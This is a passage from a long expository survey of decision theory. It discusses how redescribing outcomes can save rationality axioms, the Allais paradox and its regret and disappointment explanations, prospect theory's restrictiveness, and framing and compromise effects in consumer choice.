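We could also assume that the original description already includes everything the person cares about, so that nobody could add a distinction afterward to escape criticism. But Herb's preferences would then have been transitive from the start, because he cares which shares are on offer together and the original description would have included that.

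Filipović expects any rule of this kind to face the same dilemma. If the person's own concerns determine which outcomes differ, almost everyone will pass, because people who rank an option differently on two occasions usually have a reason. If a rule overrides those concerns, it needs a separate theory of which ones are legitimate. Such a theory would probably depend on context, since what counts as cowardly varies between cultures.

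### Developing a redescription into a theory

Baccelli and Mongin think all these rules miss the main faults of redescription. One fault is incompleteness. Philosophers sometimes add a feeling, such as regret, to one outcome but leave it out of other outcomes where the person would feel it too. Sen's examples don't have this fault.

Baccelli and Mongin also object that redescription usually saves a condition trivially, by leaving it nothing to apply to. They want the condition to *require* the puzzling choice, given the person's other choices. The example would then support the theory, just as a good scientific explanation implies the fact it explains. Broome has a different worry, that there are too many possible redescriptions, but even a single redescription that everyone accepts can be trivial in this sense.

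Baccelli and Mongin's remaining objection is that redescriptions are isolated from the rest of decision theory, where researchers have often studied the same behavior with better tools. They consider this the most important fault because fixing it might fix the others. They therefore propose a test they call *theoretical expansion*, which is to develop the redescription using those tools and see whether it still works.

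For the polite guest, Baccelli and Mongin use the approach of *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura 2008), in which a norm rules out some of the options on each menu and the person chooses from the rest. They adapt the contraction condition so that it compares only the permitted options. The norm permits x and y on the plate of three, but only x on the plate of two. Since y is no longer permitted, the adapted condition doesn't require the guest to take it, so the guest satisfies the condition only trivially.

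But this result depends on the example being so small. Suppose we add a slice w that is even smaller than x, and the guest takes y from the four slices. If we then remove w, y is still permitted, so the adapted condition requires the guest to take y again rather than switch to x. The theory therefore does rule out some behavior, even though Sen's two plates don't show it.

Following a 2001 paper by Walter Bossert, Baccelli and Mongin treat the visitor's decision as a choice under uncertainty. At first, "tea" could mean tea in a house with or without cocaine, and the visitor is willing to take the chance. After the second offer, it can only mean tea in a house with cocaine. The original, uncertain option isn't on the longer menu, so the two choices again can't violate the contraction condition. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that redescription passes their test only imperfectly in Sen's cases,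 because it connects the examples to a wider theory but still protects the condition trivially.

### Never take the largest slice

Another redescription labels each slice by its rank on the plate. A plate of two then contains "largest" and "second largest," and a plate of three adds "third largest." Baccelli and Mongin seem to be mistaken in saying that the contraction condition holds trivially here too, because the smaller menu is now part of the larger one. The guest takes the second largest of three slices, so the condition requires taking the second largest of two, which the guest does. The condition therefore implies the puzzling choice, as Baccelli and Mongin wanted. With three slices, only four of the 24 choice functions satisfy the condition under these labels, fewer than the six that fit an ordinary ranking.

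Baigent and Gaertner had already developed this idea into a theory in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest* (1996). Their chooser takes the second-largest option if one option is larger than all the others, and otherwise takes the options tied for largest. They give conditions on choices that completely describe the rule, so an analyst can test it without knowing anything about manners.

Xu (2007), in *Norm-Constrained Choices*, gives a set of five conditions for a very similar rule, without ties:

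- If there is only one slice, the guest takes nothing. (Baigent and Gaertner's guest would take it.)
- If there are two or more slices, the guest takes one.
- On any plate of three or more, there is some slice the guest doesn't take that works as a reference point. As long as it stays on the plate, removing other slices that the guest didn't take never changes the choice.
- If the guest takes x when the alternative is y, and also when the alternative is z, the guest doesn't take x from all three.
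- If the guest passes over x on some plate, and again in a pair with the slice taken from that plate, the guest also passes over x in a pair with any other slice from it.

None of these conditions refers to size. Xu proves that choices satisfy all five exactly when there is a ranking in which the guest always takes the second option from the top. The ranking comes from choices between two slices, where the slice the guest leaves must be the larger one. The conditions guarantee that this ranking contains no cycles.

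To see why the guest takes the *second* largest slice from bigger plates, let a and b be the largest and second largest slices, and suppose the guest takes some smaller slice c. The largest slice, a, turns out to be the reference point, so the guest must still take c if only a, b and c are left. But the guest also takes c when the only other slice is a or b, because c is smaller than both. By the fourth condition, the guest then can't take c from all three, which contradicts the assumption. Xu's proof also rules out taking a, so the guest must take b.

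The fourth condition is the opposite of ordinary utility maximization with a strict ranking, where someone who prefers x to y and x to z must pick x from all three. Leaving aside plates with a single slice, there are 24 choice functions with three slices. Politeness allows six of them and an ordinary ranking allows six others, so each theory has an area of 0.25. An analyst who would accept either explanation has a theory with an area of 0.5. Allowing for politeness therefore makes the test easier to pass, but it still rules out half of the choice functions.

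Someone can fit the rule without being polite. Xu also studies people who choose the median, which he connects with the teaching of Confucius. With two or three slices, they make the same choices as the polite guest. With four, the polite guest takes the second largest, and Xu's median chooser takes the third largest. We therefore can't tell from choices on Sen's two plates whether someone is being polite or moderate.

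This approach succeeds only if the analyst specifies the norm. If norms can forbid anything, an analyst can explain any choice by supposing that a norm forbade everything else on the menu. *Choice, norms and revealed preference* reaches a similar conclusion and recommends studying particular classes of norms instead of norms in general.

### A theory that should fit everything

Some philosophers don't think a theory of rationality is at fault if it allows any behavior. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, argues that *any* behavior should be compatible with maximizing expected utility, which is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Whatever the behavior, someone's only aim could be to behave in exactly that way, and doing so would then be a good way to achieve it.

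Schwarz thinks economists and philosophers are using the same name for two different projects. Economists want to predict what people will buy, and they do this by assuming that utility depends on material goods and not, for example, on how someone acquired them. Philosophers like Schwarz want a general account of how to act on one's goals and information, whatever the goals are. For them, an outcome has to include everything the person cares about, so it already includes politeness. Schwarz denies that this is an ad hoc repair, since a philosopher can treat every outcome as a complete description of how the world would be if the person made that choice.

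This also gives Schwarz an objection to Broome's rule. Imagine someone who prefers x to y even though reason requires indifference between them. She chooses x whenever she can and would pay to get it. Broome's rule counts x and y as the same outcome, so her utility function must give them the same value, and paying for x violates the theory. Schwarz thinks she is doing exactly what she should given her desire, but the desire itself is irrational. Herb, too, may be choosing as he should given an irrational desire.

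Schwarz's position is consistent, but it means that choices alone can't test the theory, and he says that the theory makes no predictions by itself. Its area is 1 and everyone passes, so its predictive success on Selten's measure is always zero. To predict anything, we have to add a claim about what the person wants. For instance, if we assume that the guest wants the largest slice that manners allow, we can predict which slice they will take from the next plate.

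### Giving up universal transitivity

Filipović suggests giving up finer descriptions instead. An outcome would be something that people can choose or exchange regardless of what else is on offer, so staying home would be the same outcome whether the alternative is Rome or mountaineering. A stolen $100 and a gift of $100 would still be different outcomes, because their histories differ whatever the menu.

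The *money pump*, a standard argument for transitivity, gives one reason to prefer these coarser descriptions. Suppose Maurice has a mountaineering trip booked and will pay a trader $10 for any swap he prefers. He pays to exchange the trip for Rome, then pays again to stay home. When the trader offers him the mountaineering trip again, he pays a third time to take it because he thinks refusing would be cowardly. He now has his original trip and $30 less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

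Redescribing Maurice's preferences as transitive doesn't protect him from a money pump, because the last offer makes staying at home cowardly. Broome replies that this is unfair, as if the trader had stolen Maurice's shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader knows nothing Maurice doesn't. If people with transitive preferences can still lose money this way, we can't use money pumps to justify transitivity.

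With coarser descriptions, Maurice and Herb both violate transitivity, so transitivity again rules out some preferences. But Maurice still seems reasonable, so Filipović proposes that rationality requires transitivity only in some situations. He cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who judges decision rules by how well they perform in a particular environment. If Maurice finds all three options acceptable, he can take the first one offered and never go around the cycle. Filipović also mentions a review of more than 100 studies of people violating the usual axioms, which found no evidence that anyone had exploited these people with a money pump.

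Filipović presents this as a brief draft, and it leaves open which situations are exempt. He suggests that intransitive preferences can be rational when people judge options by two or more considerations, some of which matter only in certain pairings. That describes Maurice, but it may also describe Filipović's other version of Herb, who rates Fiat lower when comparing it with Volkswagen because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. To exempt Maurice but not Herb, we would still have to judge which considerations are good, as we did under Broome's rule.

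## Regret and extra parameters in the Allais paradox

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how people choose between lotteries. It says they choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that violate this theory, but that many people make and he thought reasonable. Philosophers have mostly tried to save the theory by redescribing the prizes, while economists have developed alternatives, often with more parameters.

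### The two choices

An urn holds 100 numbered balls, and the ball that comes out determines the prize, in millions of French francs:

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

People first choose between A and B, then between C and D. Many choose A and D. If u is the utility of money, these choices require

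u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0)

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides of the first line leaves 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0). Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides of the second leaves the reverse inequality, so no utility function for money satisfies both.

In the table, C and D differ from A and B only in the last column, where both options in each choice pay the same. Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle* requires people to ignore such shared prizes. It is a form of separability, with balls in place of goods. The ranking of prizes on balls 1 to 11 must not depend on what the other balls pay. Someone who prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D. Of the four possible pairs of choices, expected utility allows only A with C and B with D.

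Baccelli and Mongin explain how Allais defended choosing A and D. A is certain and already pays a fortune, so a prudent person may refuse to risk it for any chance of more. In the second choice, both options will probably pay nothing, so it makes sense to choose D for its larger prize. Allais also argued that a 1 percent chance of nothing matters more when it stands alone, as in B, than when it raises the chance of nothing from 89 to 90 percent, as in D.

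### Adding regret to the outcome

A person who picks B and draws ball 11 has given up a guaranteed 100 million and won nothing. Someone who picks D and draws the same ball also wins nothing, but would probably have won nothing anyway. If the first person feels regret and the second doesn't, we can treat "nothing with regret" and "nothing without regret" as different outcomes. Ball 11 then gives different outcomes under B and D, so the sure-thing principle doesn't apply.

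Suppose winning nothing without regret has utility 0, winning 100 million has utility 1, and winning 500 million has utility 1.2. D then has a higher expected utility than C, 0.12 to 0.11. Without regret, B would also be slightly better than A, 1.01 to 1. If winning nothing with regret has utility r, the expected utility of B is 1.01 + 0.01r, which is less than 1 when r is below −1. Expected utility therefore fits both choices if regret lowers the utility of winning nothing by more than the difference in utility between 100 million and nothing.

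As with Varian's missing good, we can ask how important the added variable would have to be. If someone's utility is proportional to money, 500 million is worth 5 instead of 1.2, so r would have to be below −39. Regret is a more plausible explanation for people who care little about the difference between two enormous prizes.

If we assume that regret is never pleasant, the repaired theory still rules out one pair of choices. Choosing B and C would require u(500) to be below 1.1 and r to be above 0, which would make regret pleasant. Under this assumption, the theory fits three of the four pairs, up from two before the repair. If r can be any number, it fits all four.

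Howard Raiffa described this kind of repair in 1968 without endorsing it, and complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero." The psychologist Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that, without constraints, an analyst can always interpret the outcomes so that the axioms hold. The theory then "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints." If a theory fits every choice, we can't use it to predict what people will do, and we can't use it to advise them because no choice would go against the advice.

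### Risk as part of the outcome

Features other than regret could also distinguish the two outcomes. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone near the end of life whose children will receive the prize. The draw happens after the person's death, and the children never learn about it, so nobody will feel regret or frustration. The person may still choose the safe option because they dislike taking risks. The textbook therefore adds "incurred avoidable risk" to the outcome. This feature applies to B, because the person could have avoided all risk by choosing A, but not to D, which had no safe alternative.

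This label describes the whole gamble and its alternatives, not what the person receives. If every outcome is labeled this way, no two gambles share an outcome, so the sure-thing principle never applies. Making the menu part of every option has the same effect.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accepts that expected utility theory then makes predictions only together with an assumption about what people want and believe. Sometimes that assumption is safe. Players in a world chess tournament want to win and know where the pieces are, so their moves could conflict with the theory. In the Allais case, we would have to assume how much the person dislikes risk, and we would need evidence for that assumption other than the two choices we want to explain.

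The textbook also acknowledges a drawback. In John von Neumann's method of measuring utility, people compare lotteries over any outcomes they care about, but adding context to the outcomes makes some of these lotteries impossible. In an example from Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child directly, because that is fairer. If we include this concern in the outcomes, two of them are "Abbie gets the treat without a lottery" and "Ben gets the treat without a lottery." Von Neumann's method requires the mother to rank a lottery between these two outcomes, but no lottery can lead to either. Likewise, nobody can be certain to receive "nothing, after taking an avoidable risk."

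Lara Buchak argues against such an unrestricted view of utility in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), while Richard Bradley largely endorses redescription in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). Bradley also builds on a theory by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey that avoids the impossible lotteries by having people rank propositions instead. For example, the mother can consider how much she would like it to be true that one of the children gets the treat without a lottery. In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (2020), Mongin and Baccelli object that preferences over propositions usually don't fix a person's probabilities and utilities well enough to separate beliefs from desires, so this method determines utility less precisely than von Neumann's did.

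### Working the feeling out as a theory

In their later paper, Baccelli and Mongin apply their test of theoretical expansion to the Allais case, which means allowing for regret on every ball, not only on ball 11. For example, someone who chooses A and draws one of balls 1 to 10 has missed out on 500 million and might regret that too.

Baccelli and Mongin first try *minimax regret*, a rule that Savage proposed in 1951. For each ball, the person's regret is the difference in utility between the best prize available on that ball and the prize they get. The person chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. With the utilities above, the largest regret is 0.2 for A (winning 100 million instead of 500) and 1 for B (winning nothing instead of 100 million), so the person chooses A. But balls 12 to 100 cause no regret in either choice, so C has the same regrets as A, and D the same as B,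 and the person chooses C over D. The rule satisfies the sure-thing principle, so it can't explain the paradox. More sophisticated rules that compare prizes ball by ball fail for the same reason.

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's 1982 regret theory allows someone to choose both A and D, by assuming that each lottery is drawn separately. Someone who picks B and wins nothing then knows that A would have paid 100 million, while someone who picks D and wins nothing knows only that C had an 11 percent chance of paying, and so has less to regret. This matches the original intuition, but the theory violates the sure-thing principle.

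Disappointment, unlike regret, compares the prize with what the *same* lottery might have paid. In David Bell's theory of disappointment, it depends on how far the prize falls short of the lottery's average payout. The averages are 139 million for B and 50 million for D, so winning nothing is more disappointing with B. Baccelli and Mongin say that a very cautious person, who judges each lottery by its worst result, would choose A and D, but this seems to be a mistake. The average for C is only 11 million, so its worst result is less disappointing than D's, and the cautious person would choose C.

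The theory does reproduce the paradox if the person averages over the possible results instead. Suppose that only shortfalls of more than 100 million reduce utility, and that they reduce it by 2 units. This lowers the value of B from 1.01 to 0.99, just below A, and leaves D ahead of C. The result depends heavily on the exact form of disappointment. If every million of shortfall reduced utility by the same amount, that amount would have to lie in a range only about 2.5 percent wide for the person to choose A and D, whatever the utility of 500 million. Defining disappointment as a function of the lottery therefore gives the repair some empirical content, because the same function must also fit the person's other choices.

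Baccelli and Mongin conclude that redescription can keep the sure-thing principle or produce the paradox, but not both. The version that produces the paradox breaks the principle because disappointment depends on comparisons between balls. They consider this worse than the result for Sen's polite guest, where the threatened condition at least held trivially.

But the dilemma depends on applying the principle to amounts of money. If the outcomes include disappointment, the disappointed person in the example above is maximizing expected utility. Someone who shares Schwarz's view can agree and say that the principle was never about money alone. Baccelli and Mongin can reply, as they do about Sen's examples, that this saves the principle only trivially.

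Baccelli and Mongin judge redescription more favorably for the Ellsberg paradox. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which is black or yellow. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow." The first choice suggests that red is more likely than black, and the second that it is less likely. One solution is to number the balls and separate uncertainty about their colors from uncertainty about which number is drawn. A bet on red then has a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the colors are, while a bet on black has a chance of 0, 1/3 or 2/3, depending on the colors. In *second-order expected utility* theories, people calculate the expected utility for each possible set of colors, transform the results with a curved function, and then average them. If that function is the square root and the four possible colorings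 are equally likely, red beats black by 0.58 to 0.49, and "black or yellow" beats "red or yellow" by 0.82 to 0.80. The theory therefore implies the puzzling choices, and the sure-thing principle still holds, not just trivially, for each kind of uncertainty separately. However, they point out that this solution works by redescribing what people are uncertain about and by modifying expected utility theory, not by redescribing the outcomes.

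### Adding parameters instead

*Cumulative prospect theory*, which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, leaves the outcomes as amounts of money and changes how people weight the probabilities. In a common version with three parameters, the utility of an amount z is z^α, and the weight on a probability p of the better prize is

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

Here α controls how quickly the value of extra money declines, γ how much people distort probabilities, and δ how optimistic they are overall. When all three equal 1, people choose the option with the highest average payout.

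Let γ be 0.5 and δ be 1, and keep the same utilities for the prizes. The 99 percent chance that B pays at least 100 million gets a weight of only 0.91, so the 1 percent chance of nothing counts as 9 percent. This lowers B's value to 0.96, and the person chooses A. In the second choice, the chances of 10 and 11 percent get almost the same weight, 0.25 and 0.26. D's larger prize then gives it a value of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for C, so the person chooses D. Prospect theory therefore agrees with Allais's idea that a small chance of nothing matters more by itself than when it is added to a large one.

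The same formula can also produce the opposite pattern, B and C, if δ is 3, γ is 1 and the utility of 500 million is 1.05. Since prospect theory includes expected utility as a special case, it can fit all four pairs of choices, and no answers to Allais's two questions could contradict it. We need data on more lotteries to learn whether the theory rules anything out.

### Completeness and restrictiveness

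Selten's area can't measure how much such a theory rules out. Suppose we want to predict people's average valuations of 25 lotteries. Each possible data set is then a point in 25-dimensional space. With three parameters, prospect theory's predictions form a three-dimensional surface in that space. The surface has zero volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has zero area. A random data set almost never lies exactly on the surface, so the theory's Selten area is zero. Any other formula with fewer than 25 parameters also has a Selten area of zero, even if it can come extremely close to every possible data set.

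In *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* (2026), Fudenberg, Gao and Liang measure distance instead. They illustrate the difference with data sets that each contain two numbers between 0 and 1. One model requires the second number to be larger than the first. Another divides the square of possible data sets into a fine grid and allows every other cell. Each model allows half of all data sets, so they are equally strict by Selten's measure. But any data set that breaks the second model's rule is very close to one that obeys it, so on the distance measure the second model scores only 0.02, compared with about 0.30 for the first.

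The main example uses data from an experiment in Zurich, in which 179 people gave their *certainty equivalent* for each of 25 lotteries with two possible prizes. This is the sure amount they would accept in place of the lottery. One lottery offered a 95 percent chance of 20 Swiss francs and otherwise nothing. Its average payout was 19 francs, and the average certainty equivalent was about 15.

*Completeness* measures how well a model fits the real data. It compares three average squared errors, each calculated on answers not used in fitting: the error of a simple baseline (here the lottery's average payout), of the model with its best parameters, and of the best possible prediction for each lottery, which is the average certainty equivalent. Even the best prediction has some error, because people value the same lottery differently. Completeness is the model's reduction in error from the baseline,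 divided by the best prediction's reduction. In an earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) report errors of 98.32 for the baseline, 63.75 for prospect theory and 61.87 for the best prediction. Prospect theory's completeness is therefore 34.57/36.45, or 95 percent.

*Restrictiveness* measures how badly the model fits randomly generated data. The analyst draws certainty equivalents at random and keeps only the data sets that meet basic requirements. Here, each certainty equivalent must lie between the lottery's two prizes, and it must be higher for a lottery with better prizes or a higher chance of the better one. The analyst then fits the model to each data set and divides the model's average error by the baseline's. A model that can match every data set scores 0, and one that does no better than the baseline scores 1.

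Fudenberg and colleagues found that prospect theory's restrictiveness was 0.28. They also tested *disappointment aversion*, Faruk Gul's two-parameter theory in which people give extra weight to results worse than the lottery's certainty equivalent. Its restrictiveness was 0.47, but its completeness was only 27 percent. Prospect theory fits the data much better, partly because it can fit almost anything that meets the basic requirements.

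We can use random data as a benchmark here too, much as Selten subtracted the area from the pass rate. A restrictiveness of 0.28 means that prospect theory removes about 72 percent of the baseline's error on random data, compared with 95 percent on real data, a difference of 23 percentage points. Disappointment aversion removes 53 percent of the error on random data and 27 percent on real data, so it fits random valuations better than real ones.

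The 2020 version of the paper, which used a slightly different definition of restrictiveness, shows what each parameter contributes:

| Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| α (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| α and γ | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| γ and δ | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| α, γ and δ | 0.95 | 0.29 |

Adding α to the other two parameters raises completeness by only 0.04 but lowers restrictiveness by 0.20, so most of the extra flexibility goes into fitting patterns that people don't show. The probability distortion parameter, γ, is much more useful. Adding it to expected utility raises completeness from 0.18 to 0.84.

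The scores also depend on which lotteries the analyst includes. In the 2020 version, prospect theory's restrictiveness rose to 0.50 for lotteries with three possible prizes, like Allais's option B. Fudenberg, Gao and You's *Model Restrictiveness in Functional and Structural Settings* found that models look more restrictive when the analyst considers a continuous range of situations instead of a finite set.

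### Counting the accepted parameter values

These measures score a theory using its best parameters, chosen after seeing the data. But economists who use prospect theory consider some parameter values more plausible than others. They usually expect γ to be well below 1, for example. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, treats such expectations as part of the theory. A theory then consists of a formula and a probability distribution over its parameters, and we can test it by drawing parameters from that distribution instead of fitting them.

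In a simple example of Einsiedler's, the true average outcomes in two situations are 0.15 and 0.62. The theory predicts θ² in the first situation and θ in the second. The best value, θ = 0.51, gives predictions of 0.26 and 0.51, with a completeness of 0.78. If the theory instead specifies in advance a distribution for θ centered near 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.08, random draws from it have an average completeness of 0.66. Economists who are unsure of the right value lose some accuracy on average, even if they are right about where it probably lies.

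Einsiedler divides restrictiveness into two parts. The first is the average distance between random data sets and the nearest prediction the formula can make. A formula scores 0 if it can match any data set, 0.25 if its only prediction is at the middle of every range, and 1 if its only prediction is the most extreme one. The second part is how strongly the parameter distribution favors some of the formula's predictions over others. If the distribution spreads its probability evenly over a tenth of the predictions and excludes the rest, this part is 0.9. To combine the parts, Einsiedler subtracts each from 1, multiplies the results, and subtracts the product from 1.

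For the lotteries from Zurich, Einsiedler took the accepted parameter values for prospect theory and expected utility from a meta-analysis of 812 estimates in 166 papers, and those for disappointment aversion from three other studies. (The meta-analysis included the Zurich study, so the test isn't fully independent, though one study has little influence on the total.)

| Theory | Restrictiveness of the formula | Restrictiveness with accepted parameters | Completeness when fitted | Completeness with accepted parameters | Share kept |
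|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 0.140 | 0.956 | 0.972 | 0.641 | 66% |
| Expected utility | 0.336 | 0.877 | 0.616 | 0.521 | 85% |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.281 | 0.956 | 0.626 | 0.020 | 3% |

We can't compare these scores directly with Fudenberg and colleagues' because Einsiedler uses the midpoint between the two prizes as the baseline. The midpoint predicts much worse than the average payout, which has a completeness of 0.493 on this scale. Einsiedler also draws random data sets from all values between the prizes, without requiring better lotteries to have higher values. None of the 1,000 random data sets met this requirement, so its area is practically zero, but all of them were close to data sets that did, and its restrictiveness is only 0.046.

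The formulas alone therefore exclude little behavior, but the accepted parameter values exclude most of what remains. For prospect theory, these values narrow the predictions about as much as spreading them evenly over a twentieth of those the formula allows. When Einsiedler considers only the formulas, prospect theory fits best but is the least restrictive. With the accepted parameters, it still fits best, and it is as restrictive as disappointment aversion and more restrictive than expected utility. Expected utility would be more restrictive than prospect theory only if we gave the formula more than five times as much weight as the parameters in measuring restrictiveness.

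The accepted values also matter for prediction. Drawing prospect theory's parameters evenly from the whole permitted range gives a completeness of −0.495, worse than guessing the midpoint. Disappointment aversion hardly improves on the midpoint even with its accepted values, so nearly all of its fitted accuracy comes from choosing parameters after seeing the data.

A distribution over parameters can also describe differences between people, instead of uncertainty about the average person. Einsiedler tests this reading by comparing each theory's predicted spread of valuations with the actual spread. The measure differs from ordinary completeness, but 1 is again a perfect score. With the best-fitting mix of people, prospect theory scores 0.890, compared with only 0.287 when a single prospect theory rule applies to everyone. Disappointment aversion scores 0.532 and expected utility 0.189, because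 neither can produce enough variety with any mix of parameters.

The same people also valued 25 lotteries over losses, which the accepted parameters predicted poorly. Fitted to the losses, prospect theory had a completeness of 0.980. With parameters from earlier studies of losses, it scored −0.293, and the other two theories scored lower. The best-fitting value of α was 1.40, but the distribution based on earlier studies put only about a 2 percent probability on values above 1.4. Einsiedler attributes this mainly to the two largest lotteries, where people were more averse to risk than the formula allows with its usual parameters. Averaged over gains and losses, prospect theory with the accepted parameters scored 0.174, while predicting that people value every lottery at its average payout, which requires no parameters, scored 0.439.

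## Hidden information, defaults and other framing effects

What people learn from a menu can change their choice. Sen's visitor declined tea after the rest of the offer revealed something about the host. Economists have used the same idea to explain how people respond to product ranges, default settings and the wording of questions.

### The compromise effect

Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, offered 106 people two Minolta cameras, priced at $169.99 and $239.99. Half chose each one. They offered another 115 people the same two cameras and a $469.99 model. Of these, 22 percent chose the cheapest, 57 percent the middle one and 21 percent the most expensive.

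This is an example of the *compromise effect*, in which people choose a product more often once a more extreme one makes it the middle option. If everyone had a fixed ranking, the new camera would attract some buyers and nobody else would switch. It should also take more of its buyers from the middle camera, which it resembles, than from the cheapest. Instead, the middle camera's share of the sales of the two cheaper models rose from 50 to 72 percent. (Its share of all sales rose by only 7 points, which could be chance in groups of this size.)

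Simonson and Tversky attribute the effect to *extremeness aversion*. They suppose that people compare the products and give disadvantages more weight than advantages. The middle camera has only small disadvantages compared with either of the others, while the cheapest and the most expensive each have a large disadvantage compared with the other.

### What a product line tells a buyer

Birger Wernerfelt proposed a rational explanation in 1995. Many buyers know how their tastes compare with other people's, but not which product suits those tastes. Suppose a buyer knows that 40 percent of people care less about photography than she does, and she assumes that each camera in a shop suits an equal share of its customers. If the shop has two cameras, she belongs to the lower half and buys the cheaper one. If it has three, she belongs to the middle third and buys the middle one. Her choices violate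 the contraction condition even though her tastes stay the same.

This simple rule makes some buyers switch, but it doesn't reproduce the figures from the experiment. If everyone followed it, a third of buyers would choose each of the three cameras, so the two cheaper ones would still sell equally well. For 57 percent to choose the middle camera, many people would have to think of themselves as close to average.

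*Contextual Inference in Markets* (Kamenica, 2008) adds firms that respond to these inferences. The compromise effect can then persist in equilibrium, where neither buyers nor firms would gain by acting differently. A firm may also introduce a "premium loss leader," an expensive product of excessively high quality that increases demand for its other products.

Both explanations predict that adding an expensive camera to the menu will lead more people to choose the middle one, but they differ on when this effect should disappear. If buyers are learning from the menu, the addition should not affect people who already know the market and their own tastes, or who know that the products on the menu were selected at random. If people just dislike extremes, these buyers should still shift toward the middle camera. The learning explanation also implies that people's beliefs about the products should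 predict how much their choices change.

### What the tests found

Simonson and Tversky repeated the camera experiment with people who had first looked through five cameras, including the three above. The compromise effect persisted, so ignorance of what was on the market can't fully explain it. The learning account could still hold if people took the shorter list as a hint about which of the five were worth considering.

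Another result fits both explanations. When people chose between two calculator batteries, 43 percent preferred the one that lasted 14 hours to the one that lasted 12 hours but was less likely to corrode. The share rose to 60 percent when the list also showed an unavailable 16-hour battery, and fell to 34 percent when it showed an unavailable 10-hour battery instead. People could choose only the same two batteries each time, but they could learn something about the market from the unavailable one.

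Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, measured what people learned by asking them where the available products stood on a scale of price and quality. They used the answers to calculate how much inference alone should change people's choices. Inference accounted for two thirds of the average context effect and about half of the variation between product categories.

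Experiments with random menus are evidence against a purely rational account. *Comparisons and Choice* (Cunningham, 2011) notes that several such experiments still found many of the familiar effects. This evidence is strongest when participants know that the menus are random, since otherwise they could reasonably try to learn from them. Cunningham suggests that people follow a rule of thumb that usually works but fails when the menu is uninformative, much as an optical illusion persists after we know about it. *The Causes of Market-dependent Valuations* (Mazar, Kőszegi and Ariely, 2014) also found that rational inference can't fully explain why the amount people will pay for a product depends on its prices in the market.

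*Testing the Role of Contextual Deliberation in the Compromise Effect* examines a different rational explanation, in which the menu affects how much people think about what they want. In five experiments with more than 1,000 participants, giving people information about the context did not eliminate the effect. Its size did depend on how much they deliberated, which the experimenters varied with time limits and in other ways. Deliberation, measured by response time, accounted for about half of the effect. (We can't add this to the two thirds above, because the experiments used different methods and the explanations may overlap.)

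### Defaults and wording

A *default* is the option that takes effect unless someone declines it. People often keep the default even when declining takes almost no effort. Craig McKenzie and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who favored organ donation were more likely to make it the default. Someone who doesn't know what to do can therefore reasonably treat a default as advice.

Wording can also convey information. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which one group read either how many shots a basketball player had made or how many the player had missed, then estimated the average for other players. People who read about shots made thought the average player scored less often, so this player looked better by comparison. A second group read a neutral description of the player together with the first group's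 estimates. Their ratings showed the usual framing effect even though they had never seen the original wording, so the inferences were enough to produce it.

### When any behavior could be learning

We can easily think of something people might have learned. Bertini, Wathieu and a coauthor found that people would pay more for high-quality products and less for low-quality ones when the range was crowded. They suggest that buyers infer from a crowded range that other people care about small differences in quality. But if the result had gone the other way, we could have said that buyers infer that the products differ little.

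The idea also extends to experiments without a market. Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Controlling for Compromise Effects Debiases Estimates of Preference Parameters*, had 550 people compare gambles with lists of seven alternatives, such as sure amounts of money. Participants tended to switch from the alternative to the gamble near the middle of the list, whatever amounts were there. This preference for the middle rows was worth 17 to 23 percent of the gamble's value. Beauchamp and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought the experimenter designed the list so that a typical person would switch near the middle, or may just have had a habit of choosing the middle.

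In *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning*, Deb and Renou (2021) determine which choices learning rules out when the analyst sees only people's choices, not their information or preferences. Suppose Mia and Tom each decide every week whether to eat at a restaurant that may be good or bad. Each goes if they think it is likely enough to be good, but their thresholds may differ.

If we look at Mia or Tom alone, learning could explain anything they do. We can suppose that Mia heard good news before every week she went and bad news before every week she stayed home. To rule anything out, we have to assume some connection between what Mia learns and what Tom learns.

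Suppose Mia goes to the restaurant in the first week and Tom doesn't, and in the second week Tom goes and Mia doesn't. These choices are impossible if they share all their information and always agree on the probability that the restaurant is good, because Mia's switch requires that probability to fall and Tom's requires it to rise. This is true even if the restaurant can change. Deb and Renou prove that opposite switches like this, between any two weeks, are the only pattern that shared beliefs rule out.

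Suppose Mia and Tom receive separate news that is always good for both or bad for both, but may be stronger for one of them. If the restaurant can't change, good news can't make either of them less confident, and bad news can't make either of them more confident, so one still can't start going in the same week that the other stops. But both switches can happen if there is a week in between when both go, because strong good news can lead Tom to start going before strong bad news leads Mia to stop.

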